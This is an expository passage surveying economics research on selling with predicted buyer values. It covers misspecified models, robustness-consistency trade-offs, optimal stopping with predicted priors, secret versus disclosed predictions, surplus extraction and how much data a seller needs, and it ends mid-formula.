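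Sellers with several products can also lose much of their revenue when their estimates of buyers' values are slightly wrong, as Madarász and Prat (2017) describe in *Sellers with Misspecified Models*. Suppose a seller offers a basic and a premium version that cost nothing to produce. Half the buyers value either version at 0.20. The seller thinks the other half value the basic version at 0.30 and the premium one at 1.00. The best prices are then 0.20 and 0.90, which leave the second group with a surplus of 0.10 from either version. If they really value the premium version at 0.99, they buy the basic one, and the seller collects 0.20 from each of them instead of 0.90.

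The loss is so large because the best menu leaves these buyers exactly indifferent between a very profitable product and a much less profitable one. In an earlier working paper, *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (2010), Madarász and Prat explain that this is typical when buyers differ in more than one respect. They propose computing the best menu as if the model were right, then discounting each product in proportion to the profit it would bring. With a 10% discount, the prices in the example become 0.18 and 0.81. The second group now gains 0.18 from buying the premium version and would gain only 0.12 from the basic one, so it buys the premium version.

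The discount makes the most profitable products more attractive, so a buyer whom the seller has slightly misjudged will not switch to a much less profitable one. The loss disappears smoothly as the model approaches the truth. Madarász and Prat also prove that any method that starts from the model's best menu needs some form of profit sharing to guarantee this.

Discounts lose money when the model is accurate. In Feng's example, charging 0.95 loses 0.03 if nobody's value has changed. Feng also considers a seller with unlimited past data who wants the loss to be proportional to ε when the Kolmogorov distance is ε, and who wants protection when only the Wasserstein distance is that small. If no range of values of width u contains more than a fraction 5√u of future customers, the smallest loss this seller can guarantee in the Wasserstein case is of order ε^(1/3). Giving up the tight Kolmogorov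 guarantee reduces it to order √ε. At ε = 0.001, these are 0.1 and 0.03, ignoring constant factors. A seller therefore has to decide which kind of error is more likely before choosing a discount.

### Buyers who arrive one at a time

A wrong prior can do more damage when the seller also has to decide how long to wait. Suppose n buyers arrive in turn, with values drawn independently from the same distribution. The seller has one item, must accept or refuse each buyer before the next arrives, and wants the item to go to someone who values it highly. The benchmark is the expected highest value among the n buyers.

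A seller who knows the distribution can guarantee 0.745 of this benchmark. Without that knowledge, the seller can guarantee 1/e, or about 0.368, by refusing the first 37% of buyers and then accepting the first one whose value exceeds all earlier values.

*Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers a seller who gets the distribution of buyers' values from a model that may be wrong. Trusting the model completely gives a robustness of zero. If the model predicts values between 2 and 3 when they are really between 0 and 1, the seller turns everyone away while waiting for a buyer with a higher value. If the predicted values are far too low, the seller accepts the first buyer.

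Their rule applies two tests. A buyer must have the highest value so far, which the seller can check without a model, and the value must also be high enough according to the predicted distribution. The seller uses the tests in three phases:

- Early on, refuse everyone.
- In the middle phase, accept a buyer who passes both tests.
- Late on, accept any buyer who has the highest value so far.

A bad prediction can affect only the middle phase. At worst, it makes the model's test impossible to pass, so selling effectively starts in the last phase, or trivial to pass, so selling starts in the middle phase. Either way, the seller follows the prediction-free rule with the wrong starting time. When selling starts after a fraction λ of the buyers, the seller finds the best buyer if that buyer arrives at some later time t and the best of the buyers before t came before λ. The second condition has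 probability λ/t, and averaging over t gives a −λ ln λ chance of finding the best buyer. The middle phase can run from 22% to 54% of the way through and still guarantee a 1/3 chance, for instance, since −λ ln λ = 1/3 at both times.

In *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time*, Kehne and Kesselheim (2025) independently found a similar rule with a simpler test and gave a formula for its consistency. The table compares their rule with choosing at random between trusting and ignoring the predicted distribution, when the number of buyers is large.

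| Robustness | Consistency, random choice | Consistency, three phases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Giving up a tenth of the worst-case guarantee raises the share from 0.37 to 0.55 when the prediction is correct. Bai and colleagues improve on this by lowering the model's threshold over time.

No rule can achieve both 0.745 and 1/e. Kehne and Kesselheim's proof uses a distribution for which a seller can reach 0.745 only by accepting high values that appear very early. They then change the distribution so that such values are common and a few far larger ones sometimes arrive later. A seller who accepts early misses the larger ones, and cannot detect the change in time because the decision concerns the first high value. However, their bound implies only that a rule with a robustness of 1/e falls short of 0.745 by at least a few billionths.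 The true shortfall could lie anywhere between that and the figures in the table.

Bai and colleagues prove a corresponding result for a seller who wants to maximise the chance of picking the single best buyer. No rule reaches both benchmarks, which are 0.580 with the true distribution and 1/e without it. To prove this, they consider true distributions that equal the predicted one cut off at an unknown maximum. The highest value so far is then all that a seller can usefully learn from past buyers, which makes the problem small enough to check by computer.

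### Small errors in a predicted distribution

Dütting and Kesselheim (2019), in *Posted pricing and prophet inequalities with inaccurate priors*, study how much a seller loses by trusting a distribution that is slightly wrong. The loss is proportional to the error, and *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (2026) gives it as nε for n buyers when the Kolmogorov distance between the assumed and true distributions is ε. If values lie between 0 and 1 and the error is 0.001, the seller loses at most 0.01 with ten buyers. With 1,000 buyers the bound is 1, which is no guarantee because the seller could never lose more than that.

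The dependence on n reflects a real danger, because a model can be right about almost every buyer and still be almost useless. Kehne and Kesselheim suppose that a model predicts a value of zero for everyone, while each of n buyers actually has a small chance, c/n, of a positive value. The prediction is wrong about only c buyers on average, but those are the only buyers who matter, and the prediction gives no information about them. For a large enough c, no rule can guarantee much more than 1/e. With 10,000 buyers and c = 20, such a model would be right about 99.8% of buyers on average.

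A Bayesian seller might respond by listing several possible distributions, assigning a probability to each, and learning which is true as buyers arrive. In *Bayesian Optimal Stopping*, AmaniHamedani, Aouad and colleagues (2026) show how to compute a policy arbitrarily close to the best one in a reasonable time. But in some cases with K candidate distributions, even the best policy achieves no more than a fraction 1/e + O(1/√K) of the highest value. With many candidates, this approach may therefore guarantee little more than having no prior at all.

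By contrast, the seller loses little by averaging over the possible values of γ, because γ is a single number that affects revenue linearly. A distribution can be wrong in many ways, including about rare buyers who account for most of the value.

### Measuring how wrong a predictor is

Lobel and colleagues used simulated predictions, so their evidence cannot show how large γ is for a working predictor or how quickly it changes. A seller could measure both just by observing who buys. Suppose the uniform seller charges slightly less than the prediction whenever it is close to 0.5. Buyers with accurate predictions accept, and about half of those with hallucinated predictions refuse, so the refusal rate is about γ/2. After 400 such offers, the estimate of γ would be within 0.1 of the truth about 95% of the time. An error of that size costs the seller around 1% of revenue at γ = 0.8.

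A rise in refusals could also mean that the prior has changed and buyers now value the item less. To tell whether the prior or the error rate is responsible, the seller could charge a random group of buyers 0.5 regardless of their predictions. That group's refusal rate depends only on the prior.

One measurement would not settle the disagreement, because the seller needs to know next month's γ and prior. Feng points out that more past data reduce sampling error but do not show how much of a sales pattern will persist. The most useful evidence would be repeated measurements of the same predictor, before and after retraining and as the market changes. If γ typically moved by less than 0.1 between measurements, the uniform seller could use the Bayesian price with little risk. If an update could move γ from 0.2 to 0.8 without the seller noticing, the seller would do better to ignore the predictor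 than to keep the old price rule.

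## Should the designer reveal the prediction?

Lobel and colleagues require the seller to disclose the prediction, while Tang and colleagues let the seller keep it secret. Sellers who prescreen bidders also keep it secret. For the uniform buyer at γ = 0.8, this choice affects revenue more than the prediction itself does. A disclosed prediction raises the seller's revenue from 0.250 to at most 0.270, while a secret one can raise it to 0.300 and, under extreme assumptions, to 0.500, which is the buyer's entire expected value for the item.

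### How a secret prediction can take the whole surplus

*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) shows when a seller can earn as much as if every bidder's willingness to pay were public, even though the bidders know things about one another that the seller does not. The seller does this by adding a bet on the other bids to each bidder's payment. A seller with a secret prediction can use the same method with a single buyer, because the bet can be on the prediction instead of a rival's bid.

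In an appendix, Lobel and colleagues give an example with a buyer whose value is either 1 or 2. Suppose the two values are equally likely, and the prediction is a hallucination with probability γ = 0.8 and otherwise equals the buyer's value. Half of all hallucinations are 1, so the prediction is 1 with probability 0.6 if the value is 1 and with probability 0.4 if the value is 2. The buyer knows how the predictor works but doesn't see the prediction. The seller always hands over the item, and the payment depends on both the buyer's report and the prediction.

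| Buyer's report | Prediction is 1 | Prediction is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | buyer receives 3 | buyer pays 7 |
| 2 | buyer pays 8 | buyer receives 2 |

A buyer with a value of 1 who reports it expects to pay 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 3 = 1. A buyer with a value of 2 who reports it expects to pay 2. If the second buyer claimed a value of 1, the expected payment would rise to 3, because that buyer is more likely to face a prediction of 2. If the first buyer claimed a value of 2, that buyer would expect to pay 4. Both buyers therefore do best by reporting truthfully, and the seller earns 1.5, the average value of the item. A tiny discount makes buyers strictly willing to take part. The best single price earns 1 without a prediction and 1.1 with a disclosed one.

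For the uniform buyer, the seller can ask for the buyer's value and charge 1 unless the answer matches the prediction exactly. When it matches, the seller sets the payment so that an honest buyer pays their value on average. At γ = 0.8, a buyer with a value of 0.5 pays 1 with probability 0.8 and receives 1.5 with probability 0.2. A buyer who lies never matches the prediction and always pays 1, so no buyer gains by lying. The seller earns 0.500.

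*Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) explains that Preston McAfee and Philip Reny extended Cremer and McLean's result to a continuum of types in 1992, and that even an arbitrarily small correlation is typically enough for the result to hold. A worse predictor does not reduce what the seller can take, but it requires larger payments. In the two-value example with γ = 0.99, the payments in the table grow to around 100 in either direction, for an item worth 1 or 2.

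### Why few economists trust these schemes

*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) calls full extraction a puzzle for mechanism design because it suggests that private information is often worth nothing to the people who have it. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) lists the assumptions that critics usually blame for this result: buyers care only about their average gain, the seller and buyers know the probabilities exactly, and buyers take part whenever they break even on average, however much they might lose.

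The seller's revenue from these payments depends heavily on knowing γ exactly. Suppose the seller uses the payments in the table, which are designed for γ = 0.8, but buyers know that γ is 0.9. A buyer with a value of 1 now expects to pay at least 1.5 and a buyer with a value of 2 expects to pay at least 2.5, so both decline to participate and the seller earns nothing. A seller who posts prices would lose very little from the same mistake.

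The scheme can also fail when there are limits on what buyers can lose. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) credits Robert with showing that full extraction fails if buyers are averse to risk or have limited liability. In the two-value example, any version that takes the whole surplus must charge the low-value buyer at least 4 for an item worth 1 when the prediction is 2.

*On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) examines a less obvious requirement, that a person's beliefs reveal their preferences. In the example, anyone who assigns probability 0.6 to a prediction of 1 must have a value of 1. If buyers could tell when a prediction was a hallucination, those with hallucinated predictions would all assign the same odds to it whatever their values, and no bet could separate them. With the uniform buyer, they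 would then refuse to take part, buyers with accurate predictions would collect their rewards, and the seller would lose 0.3 per buyer on average.

Lobel and colleagues reject these mechanisms mainly because they are not credible. *Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018) defines a mechanism as credible if the seller has no incentive to break the rules in a way that no single participant could detect. When a mechanism includes a bet on a prediction that only the seller sees, the seller has a strong incentive to misreport the prediction. If the buyer reports a value of 1 and the prediction is also 1, the seller owes the buyer 3 but could claim that the prediction was 2 and demand 7.

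### What disclosure requires

Publishing a prediction doesn't prove that the model produced it. Lobel and colleagues answer that the seller in their auction has no reason to lie. The rules already maximise expected revenue given the true predictions, so rules computed from false ones could not earn more.

Buyers do not need to see the predictions either. Lobel and colleagues point out that the seller need only announce the allocation and payment rules before bidding starts. Truthful bidding remains best for every bidder, whatever they believe about the predictions, and revenue is unchanged. With one buyer, announcing the rules means quoting a price, so a shop whose model predicts 0.4 offers the coat at 0.4. The disclosure requirement therefore restricts the seller's choice of mechanism more than it adds to what buyers must be told. It excludes mechanisms that work only because the buyer is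 uncertain about the terms.

Buyers may also learn from experience what the seller is hiding. Doval and Smolin (2025), in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, study a seller who knows whether demand is low or high, each with probability 1/2. The buyer values the good at 1/2 or 1. The higher value has probability 1/3 when demand is low and 2/3 when it is high. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 3/2 when it is high, but the buyer must agree before knowing which applies. A buyer with a value of 1/2 thinks high demand has probability 1/3 and expects to pay 1/2. A buyer with a value of 1 expects to pay 1. Both break even, and the seller takes the whole expected surplus of 3/4.

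If the state of demand persists and the buyer returns, the first purchase reveals the state to the buyer, who then keeps collecting free goods if demand is low and never comes back if it is high. Doval and Smolin prove that full transparency is optimal for the seller when the mechanism must still work for buyers who have learned all they can from using it, and the seller's information doesn't affect how much they value the good. In the example, the seller charges 1/2 when demand is low and 1 when it is high, which earns 7/12 on average. Changing the terms based on a buyer's history doesn't help the seller when the parties can exchange money.

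This argument applies to information that persists, such as a platform's stored estimate of what a customer will pay. If the seller makes a fresh prediction for each sale, with independent errors, the buyer can learn from past purchases how the predictor behaves, but not the current prediction.

A seller's choice of mechanism can also reveal the prediction, which economists call the informed principal problem. Myerson's principle of inscrutability (1983) states that the proposer loses nothing by proposing the same mechanism whatever it knows, so that others learn nothing from the proposal. *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (2022) notes that the principle can fail when refusing the proposal leads to a game whose outcome depends on beliefs about the proposer.

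Doval and Smolin cite a result by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole that an informed seller earns exactly what they would earn if their information were public, provided that values are private, payoffs are linear in money, and the seller's information is independent of the buyer's type. A useful prediction is never independent of the buyer's type, so the result does not apply. For correlated information, Lobel and colleagues cite Sergei Severinov's 2008 proof that an informed seller can capture the entire surplus under conditions like Cremer and McLean's.

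### When only the buyer knows that the prediction failed

Tang and colleagues keep the prediction secret from the buyer but assume the buyer knows whether it is accurate. As in the noise-free model, each prediction is either exact or a hallucination. The seller knows the prior but not γ.

Consistency C is again the guaranteed share of the buyer's value when the prediction is accurate. Robustness R is now the guaranteed share of the monopoly price's expected revenue when the prediction is a hallucination. This guarantee is weaker than the worst-case guarantees for libraries and auctions because it averages over values from a known prior and covers only hallucinations.

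Tang and colleagues argue that the natural adversarial prediction is an independent draw from the prior. A systematically wrong prediction still carries information. A model that always predicts 1 − v is nearly always wrong but reveals v perfectly to anyone who knows the pattern. A seller who doesn't know the pattern can't use that information. If every prediction were 0.3 too high and buyers knew it, a seller who charged the prediction would sell nothing, and a robustness of 1 in this sense would not prevent that.

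If the buyer can see the prediction, the seller can charge the predicted value with probability C and the monopoly price otherwise. This guarantees at least Cv when the prediction is accurate and at least 1 − C of the monopoly revenue when it is a hallucination, so every pair of guarantees with

C + R ≤ 1

is possible. An extreme prior shows why a seller cannot promise more for every prior. Suppose 99% of buyers value an item at one cent and 1% value it at $100. A price of $100 earns $1 on average, while a price of one cent earns one cent. Nearly every prediction is one cent, and a consistency of C then requires the seller to charge one cent or less with probability at least C. If the prediction is a hallucination, those offers earn at most 1% of the monopoly revenue, which leaves a robustness of little more than 1 − C.

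### A discount for guessing the prediction

If the seller keeps the prediction secret, it can achieve perfect consistency and still guarantee half the monopoly revenue for every prior. In Tang and colleagues' mechanism, the seller sets a default price, which is the best price at or above the prediction s. For the uniform buyer, this is 1/2 or s, whichever is higher. The buyer guesses the prediction before learning the price. The price is s if the guess is correct and the default otherwise. The buyer then sees the price and decides whether to buy.

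If the prediction is accurate, the buyer knows that it equals v. Guessing v lowers the price to v, which the buyer is just willing to pay, and any other guess leaves the price at v or higher, so the buyer can't gain by guessing wrong. The seller collects v, and the consistency is 1.

If the prediction s is a hallucination drawn from a continuous prior, the chance of guessing it exactly is zero, so the buyer faces the default price. To find the revenue, let q be the share of buyers whose values are at least s, and let q* be the share who would accept the monopoly price. Since s is drawn at random from the same distribution as the values, q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

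- When q is at least q*, the prediction is at or below the monopoly price. The seller charges the monopoly price and earns the full monopoly revenue.
- When q is below q*, the prediction is above the monopoly price. Charging s would sell to a share q of buyers at more than the monopoly price, so the seller earns at least q/q* of the monopoly revenue.

In the second case, the seller earns an average share of at least 1/2. Over all predictions, the seller therefore earns at least a fraction 1 − q*/2 of the monopoly revenue, and this fraction is never less than 1/2.

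Under the uniform prior, the mechanism beats this bound, earning 0.208 after a hallucination, or 83% of the monopoly revenue. At γ = 0.8 it earns 0.267 on average, just below the best public rule's 0.270, and the seller doesn't need to know γ. The buyer doesn't need to know whether the prediction is accurate either, because guessing their own value costs nothing and is the only guess with a real chance of being right.

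The weakness is measurement noise. If a buyer's value is 0.600 but the prediction is 0.601, the buyer's guess would be wrong and the price would stay too high. A seller could accept nearly correct guesses, but would then also give the discount to some buyers with hallucinated predictions.

### The exact trade-off

Accepting a little less than perfect consistency improves the robustness a great deal. With consistency C, the seller can leave the buyer a gain of (1 − C)v when the prediction is accurate. The buyer might gain more by pretending that it was a hallucination, so the terms for hallucinations cannot be too generous. Tang and colleagues prove that those terms are workable exactly when a buyer with value v gains from them, on average over predictions, at most

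(1 − C) × E[s] + E[max(v − s, 0)]

where E denotes an average over predictions drawn from the prior. The problem becomes ordinary monopoly pricing with a cap on how much each buyer may gain.

They then look for the prior that makes this cap most costly. In the worst case, every buyer values the item at T or more, so a price of T earns T. As the price rises above T, revenue falls along a straight line with slope β until it reaches zero. The best robustness that the seller can guarantee for every prior is the smallest value, over all positive β, of

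1 + β − C(β + β²) ln(1 + 1/β)

| Consistency | Robustness, public prediction | Robustness, secret prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

The two guarantees are equal at about 0.822, compared with 0.5 for a public prediction. These figures hold for the least favourable prior. For the uniform buyer, even a seller who publicly follows every prediction has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 2/3, so there is less to gain from secrecy.

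### A price the buyer cannot see

For the uniform buyer, the seller can extract the full surplus with a simple rule. The seller sets the price equal to the prediction and asks the buyer to commit to buying before seeing the price.

A buyer who knows that the prediction is accurate knows that the price equals v and is willing to pay it. A buyer who knows that it is a hallucination expects a price of 1/2, the average of the prior, and commits only if v is at least 1/2. This buyer therefore behaves exactly as if the seller had posted the monopoly price, and pays 1/2 on average. Both C and R equal 1. At γ = 0.8, expected revenue is

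0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.300

which is as much as a seller would earn from public prices if an alarm sounded at every hallucination. The gain over the best public rule, 0.030, is larger than that rule's own gain over ignoring the predictor.

The cap on buyers' gains explains why this is possible. At C = 1, the cap for the uniform buyer is v²/2. A buyer who purchases at the monopoly price of 1/2 gains v − 1/2, which never exceeds the cap because the difference is (1 − v)²/2.

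The seller can get the same guarantees whenever the prior's mean is no higher than its monopoly price. This holds for exponential priors and for the Beta(1,2) prior, whose mean and monopoly price are both 1/3. If the mean is lower than the monopoly price, the seller sets the hidden price above the prediction and adds a discount for guessing it. If the mean is higher, the seller scales the hidden price down until its average equals the monopoly price. For the Beta(5,1) prior, with a mean of 0.83 and a monopoly price of 0.70, this keeps the robustness at 1 and lowers the consistency to 0.84.

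Unlike a posted price, a hidden price can work despite measurement noise. If the prediction is sometimes slightly above the buyer's value v and sometimes slightly below, with an average error of zero, the expected price is still v. A small fixed discount then secures the sale, although some buyers will pay slightly more than their value.

### What the buyer must know

Tang and colleagues argue that buyers often know how much a seller could have learned about them. A buyer who accepts tracking cookies and shops while logged in can expect an accurate prediction, and one who shares nothing can expect a generic one. But the seller can usually see whether a buyer is logged in, and could use that fact directly. And a buyer who has shared a lot of data still can't tell whether the model used it.

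The hidden price keeps only part of its advantage if the buyer lacks this knowledge. A buyer who knows only that γ is 0.8 expects a price of 0.2v + 0.4 and commits if v is at least 1/2. The seller then cannot use accurate predictions for buyers with lower values, and revenue drops from 0.300 to 0.275, which is still slightly more than the best public rule earns.

### Purchases that buyers may regret

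If the price is hidden, a buyer who values the item at 0.6 might have to pay 0.9. At γ = 0.8, one purchase in six costs the buyer more than the item is worth to them. If buyers could return the item, the seller would gain nothing by hiding the price. Buyers would keep the item only if the price was at most their value v, as if they had seen it in advance, and revenue would fall to the 0.233 that the seller earns by following every prediction publicly.

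In *The Value of Information Concealment*, Fu, Liaw and colleagues (2017) find that keeping the prediction secret can multiply revenue by an arbitrarily large factor, even when no buyer may ever pay more than the item's value to them. In their example, a few buyers have extremely high values and the predictor rarely makes a prediction. When there is no prediction, the seller charges buyers the full value they report and gives those who report higher values a better chance of getting the item. When there is a prediction and the buyer's report matches it, the seller pays the buyer a reward, which makes honesty worthwhile.

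A similar design works for the uniform buyer at γ = 0.8, provided the buyer can't tell whether the prediction is accurate. If the report v does not match the prediction, the buyer gets the item with probability 1.5v (or for certain if v is above 2/3) and pays v only on getting it. If the report matches, the buyer gets the item on terms that leave a gain of 1.875v². A buyer with a value of 0.8 could report 0.4 and get the item 60% of the time for 0.4, an average gain of 0.24. Reporting honestly gives this buyer a gain of 1.2 with probability 0.2, also an average of 0.24. The seller earns about 0.316, and no buyer regrets buying.

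Fu and colleagues also prove that secrecy can at most triple revenue if the seller never pays the buyer and the virtual value rises with v under every posterior. When a posterior mixes two such distributions, the limit is sixfold. For the uniform buyer, these limits are too loose to be useful, since even the full surplus is less than twice 0.270.

The table compares the rules for the uniform buyer at γ = 0.8.

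| Rule | Average revenue | Seller must know γ | Buyer may overpay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every prediction publicly | 0.233 | no | no |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.250 | no | no |
| Discount for guessing the prediction | 0.267 | no | no |
| Best public rule | 0.270 | yes | no |
| Hidden price equal to the prediction | 0.300 | no | yes |
| Reward for a matching report | 0.316 | yes | no |
| Full surplus extraction | 0.500 | yes | yes |

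The hidden price earns 0.300 only if buyers can recognise hallucinations, and the last two rules work only if they can't. To choose between them, a seller would need to know whether buyers have this ability, which may be harder to find out than γ.

### Whether the seller will keep to the rules

Every rule in the table that earns more than 0.270 also works only if the buyer trusts the seller. Once a buyer has committed to a hidden price, the seller has an incentive to claim that the prediction was 1. Buyers who expected this would stay away. Even if the seller sealed the price in an envelope beforehand, it could put a 1 in every envelope, so someone outside the firm would have to confirm that the price came from the model.

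The guessing mechanism requires less trust because the buyer sees the price before deciding whether to buy. The seller must still fix both prices before hearing the guess, since a buyer who guesses their own value reveals what the seller could charge. Putting the prices in a sealed envelope beforehand would be enough to keep the seller from changing them. A posted price leaves the buyer nothing to check, which seems a good reason for an ordinary shop to accept 0.270 instead of 0.300.

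Sellers can avoid the trust problem if both sides can observe the information that determines payments. In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024) let participants' reports alone determine who gets what, and use an estimate only to set payments afterwards. They aim for an efficient allocation, not revenue, in markets where participants know something about a shared fact as well as their own preferences. In an advertising auction, for instance, each advertiser knows what a click is worth to it and has some idea of how often users will click. No mechanism that relies on reports alone can always give the slot to the right advertiser and get advertisers to report both pieces of information truthfully.

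The platform can solve this by counting clicks after the advertisement has run. If the true click rate is the same for every advertiser, charging the winner per click makes honest reports an equilibrium, even for an advertiser who learns what the others know. The observed click rate is noisy but right on average, which is enough when payoffs are proportional to the click rate. For other payoffs, honesty becomes approximately optimal as the data accumulate. But if click rates differ between advertisers, Bergemann and colleagues find that advertisers can manipulate the per-click payments that a platform could charge in practice.

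## Where predictions come from, and whether participants can distort them

Advertisers who can manipulate per-click payments may also be able to manipulate the data that train a predictor. Most of the Bayesian and worst-case results so far take the predictor as given. A seller can measure a predictor's error rate only if past sales reveal what buyers would have paid, and the rate will stay the same only if buyers don't change their behavior once the predictions affect their prices.

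### Setting reserves from predicted bids

Advertising platforms auction so many kinds of space on web pages that they may never have sold a particular kind before. But they know features of each space, such as its size and whether the user is on a phone, and can train a model to predict bids from them. Muñoz Medina and Vassilvitskii (2017), in *Revenue Optimization with Approximate Bid Predictions*, were the first to relate a seller's revenue to such a model's average squared error, η². They consider sales with a single bidder, whose bid is between 0 and 1.

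The simplest approach is to subtract a fixed discount d from every predicted bid. This gives up at most d per sale. By a standard inequality, a prediction exceeds the bid by more than d with probability at most η²/d², and each lost sale costs at most 1. The expected loss is therefore at most d + η²/d², and this bound is smallest when d is roughly η^(2/3). For η = 0.01, the discount is 0.046, compared with the 0.030 buffer Lobel and colleagues would use for normal noise of the same size. The discount is larger because it also allows for error distributions in which big mistakes are more common.

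Muñoz Medina and Vassilvitskii's main method sets reserves using past auctions instead of a fixed discount. The seller divides those auctions into groups with similar predicted bids, then finds the reserve that would have earned the most in each group. In a new auction, the seller uses the reserve for the group that contains the predicted bid. With enough data and narrow groups, the uniform seller would arrive at Lobel and colleagues' pricing rule without knowing the prior or γ. At γ = 0.8, for example, the reserve for the group with predictions near 0.9 would be 0.625.

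If B is the average bid, the method's revenue falls short of B by at most

(12·B·η²)^(1/3)

plus terms that vanish as the data grow. The proof shows that the best single price for any group of bids earns almost the average bid if the bids are close together. An accurate predictor makes it possible to form such groups.

The bound is weak for predictors that hallucinate. For the uniform buyer, when each prediction is either exact or hallucinated, η² is γ/6 and the bound simplifies to γ^(1/3). It therefore guarantees more than the 0.25 available without a predictor only if γ is below 1/64. At γ = 0.2 it guarantees nothing, although the best rule earns 0.435.

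The experiments are more encouraging. Muñoz Medina and Vassilvitskii compared their grouping method with the fixed discount and with an earlier algorithm that searches directly for the best reserves. On synthetic bids that rose steadily with the features, their method did worse than both when there was little noise. It beat both when the simulated buyer bid far more for a few special items, because the other methods kept prices low to avoid losing ordinary sales. On real bids from four pairs of publishers and advertisers on Google's AdExchange, it earned up to 30% more than the earlier algorithm. The AdExchange tests replayed recorded bids, so they could not show whether advertisers would have bid differently under the new reserves.

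### How much data a seller needs

Prasad and colleagues, whose auction needs only a single predicted price, also work out how many past markets a seller needs to learn a good price for markets with n bidders. To come within εnH of the best single price's average revenue with probability 1 − δ, where H is the highest possible value, it is enough to have on the order of

(log n + log(1/δ))/ε²

past markets.

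The number of bidders matters little because a single price is a simple rule. In one past market, revenue rises linearly with the price, except that it drops each time the price passes a bidder's value. With m markets there are at most mn such drops, so changing the price can produce only a limited number of different patterns of good and bad results. A price is therefore unlikely to look good in a large sample by luck. For n = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 4,000 markets, ignoring constant factors. A million bidders would require only 1.7 times as many.

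However, the permitted error can be very large, and in this example it is 50H. If only about 20 of the 1,000 bidders buy at the best price, revenue is at most 20H, so the guarantee is worthless. Reducing the error to 2H would take about 2.5 million markets.

The result also assumes that past and future markets come from the same distribution and that the seller has seen every bidder's value. Even then, the best single price may be wrong for many markets. Suppose every bidder values the item at 1 in half the markets and at 2 in the other half. Any single price earns at most 1 per bidder on average, while charging the right price in each market would earn 1.5. A seller who always predicts a price of 2 can rely on the consistency guarantee in only half the markets.

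A seller can use public information about each market, such as the season, to set a different price in each. A more complex pricing rule needs data from more markets to train it. Prasad and colleagues point out that the seller can train the rule either to predict the best price or to maximise revenue directly. The second approach penalises an overestimate according to the sales it loses.

*The Sample Complexity of Auctions with Side Information* (Devanur, Huang and Psomas, 2015) studies a seller who has a separate signal about each bidder, such as income or past purchases. It assumes that bidders with higher signals are at least as likely as bidders with lower signals to value the item above any given amount. When a new bidder arrives, the seller may have no records of anyone with exactly the same signal, so it uses records of bidders with slightly lower signals. These records may understate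 the new bidder's likely value, but Devanur and colleagues prove that an auction designed for one set of distributions earns at least as much when the bidders' values come from higher ones.

The amount of data a seller needs depends on how much revenue comes from rare bidders. To earn 90% of the best possible revenue from one buyer, a seller needs on the order of 23,000 records if the top 10% of signals provide 10% of revenue. If the top 1% provide that much, the figure is 230,000.

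Muñoz Medina and Vassilvitskii object that nobody can verify the assumption about higher signals. Hallucinations can violate it. In the earlier example where hallucinations tended to be high, a prediction of 0.9 leaves a 12% chance that the value is below 0.4, compared with 8% after a prediction of 0.5.

A seller's records often leave out the buyer values the seller most needs to know. Suppose a seller has always charged 0.5 and half of all buyers have refused. If the values of those who refused are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, lowering the price to 0.45 would earn slightly less than before. If they all value the item at 0.45, the same change would raise revenue from 0.25 to 0.45. The sales records are identical in both cases. *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (2026) studies this problem for auctions in which bidders below the reserve do not bid. More data at the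 same price would not distinguish the two cases, so a seller who wants to know γ or the prior needs records from a range of prices.

### Predicting types or recommending outcomes

A seller who keeps only the winners' names and the prices they paid cannot train a model to predict everyone's values, but may still be able to train one to recommend who should win. *Mechanism design augmented with output advice* distinguishes predicting types from recommending an outcome. It measures a recommendation by comparing how well it would perform for the actual participants with how well the best outcome would.

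Judging a prediction by the outcome it would produce can be more informative than measuring its distance from the truth. Suppose 51 people live in one village and 50 in another, 1 kilometre to the east, and the council wants to minimise the total distance to a library. The best site is the larger village, for a total of 50 kilometres. Predicted sites 1 kilometre east and 1 kilometre west of it are equally far from the best site, but the eastern one gives a total of 51 kilometres, only 2% more than the minimum, while the western one gives 151.

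Recommendations contain less information, which sometimes weakens the guarantees. For ten machines, a planner with only a recommended schedule can achieve a consistency of 4 with a robustness of 33. Chan and colleagues achieve a robustness of 18 with the same consistency, but they need a predicted time for every job on every machine.

In other problems, a bad recommendation does no harm. Some auctions of many goods choose the allocation with the highest total value to the bidders from a limited list. The seller can add the recommended allocation to that list, and the auction will choose it if it is the best possible and choose another if it is bad.

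Recommended prices are also easier to check than predicted values. A shop can test a recommended price by charging it to some randomly chosen customers, charging others a different price, and comparing the revenue. To check a predicted value, the shop would need to know the most each customer would have paid, which its sales records do not show. In a truthful auction, both kinds of prediction are easy to check because bidders bid their true values, provided they have no reason to think about future auctions.

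### How a buyer gains by hiding a high value

Suppose the uniform buyer shops twice and values the item equally both times. The seller charges 0.50 on the first visit and uses the buyer's response to predict their value. If the buyer accepts, the value seems to lie between 0.5 and 1, and the best second price is again 0.50. If the buyer refuses, the value seems to lie between 0 and 0.5, and the best second price is 0.25.

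If buyers respond honestly, the seller earns 0.5625 over the two visits, compared with 0.5 from charging 0.5 both times. But a buyer with a value of 0.6 gains only 0.1 on each visit by being honest, or 0.2 in total. If the same buyer refuses the first offer, the second price drops to 0.25 and the buyer gains 0.35.

Every buyer with a value between 0.5 and 0.75 does better by refusing the first offer. Revenue then falls to 0.375, a quarter less than if the seller had learned nothing. The buyer responds honestly to the second offer because that response can't affect any later prices.

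Impatience reduces this incentive. If the buyer counts gains on the second visit at a fraction w of their full value, only buyers with values between 0.5 and 0.5 + w/4 hide them, and the seller earns

0.5625 − 0.1875w

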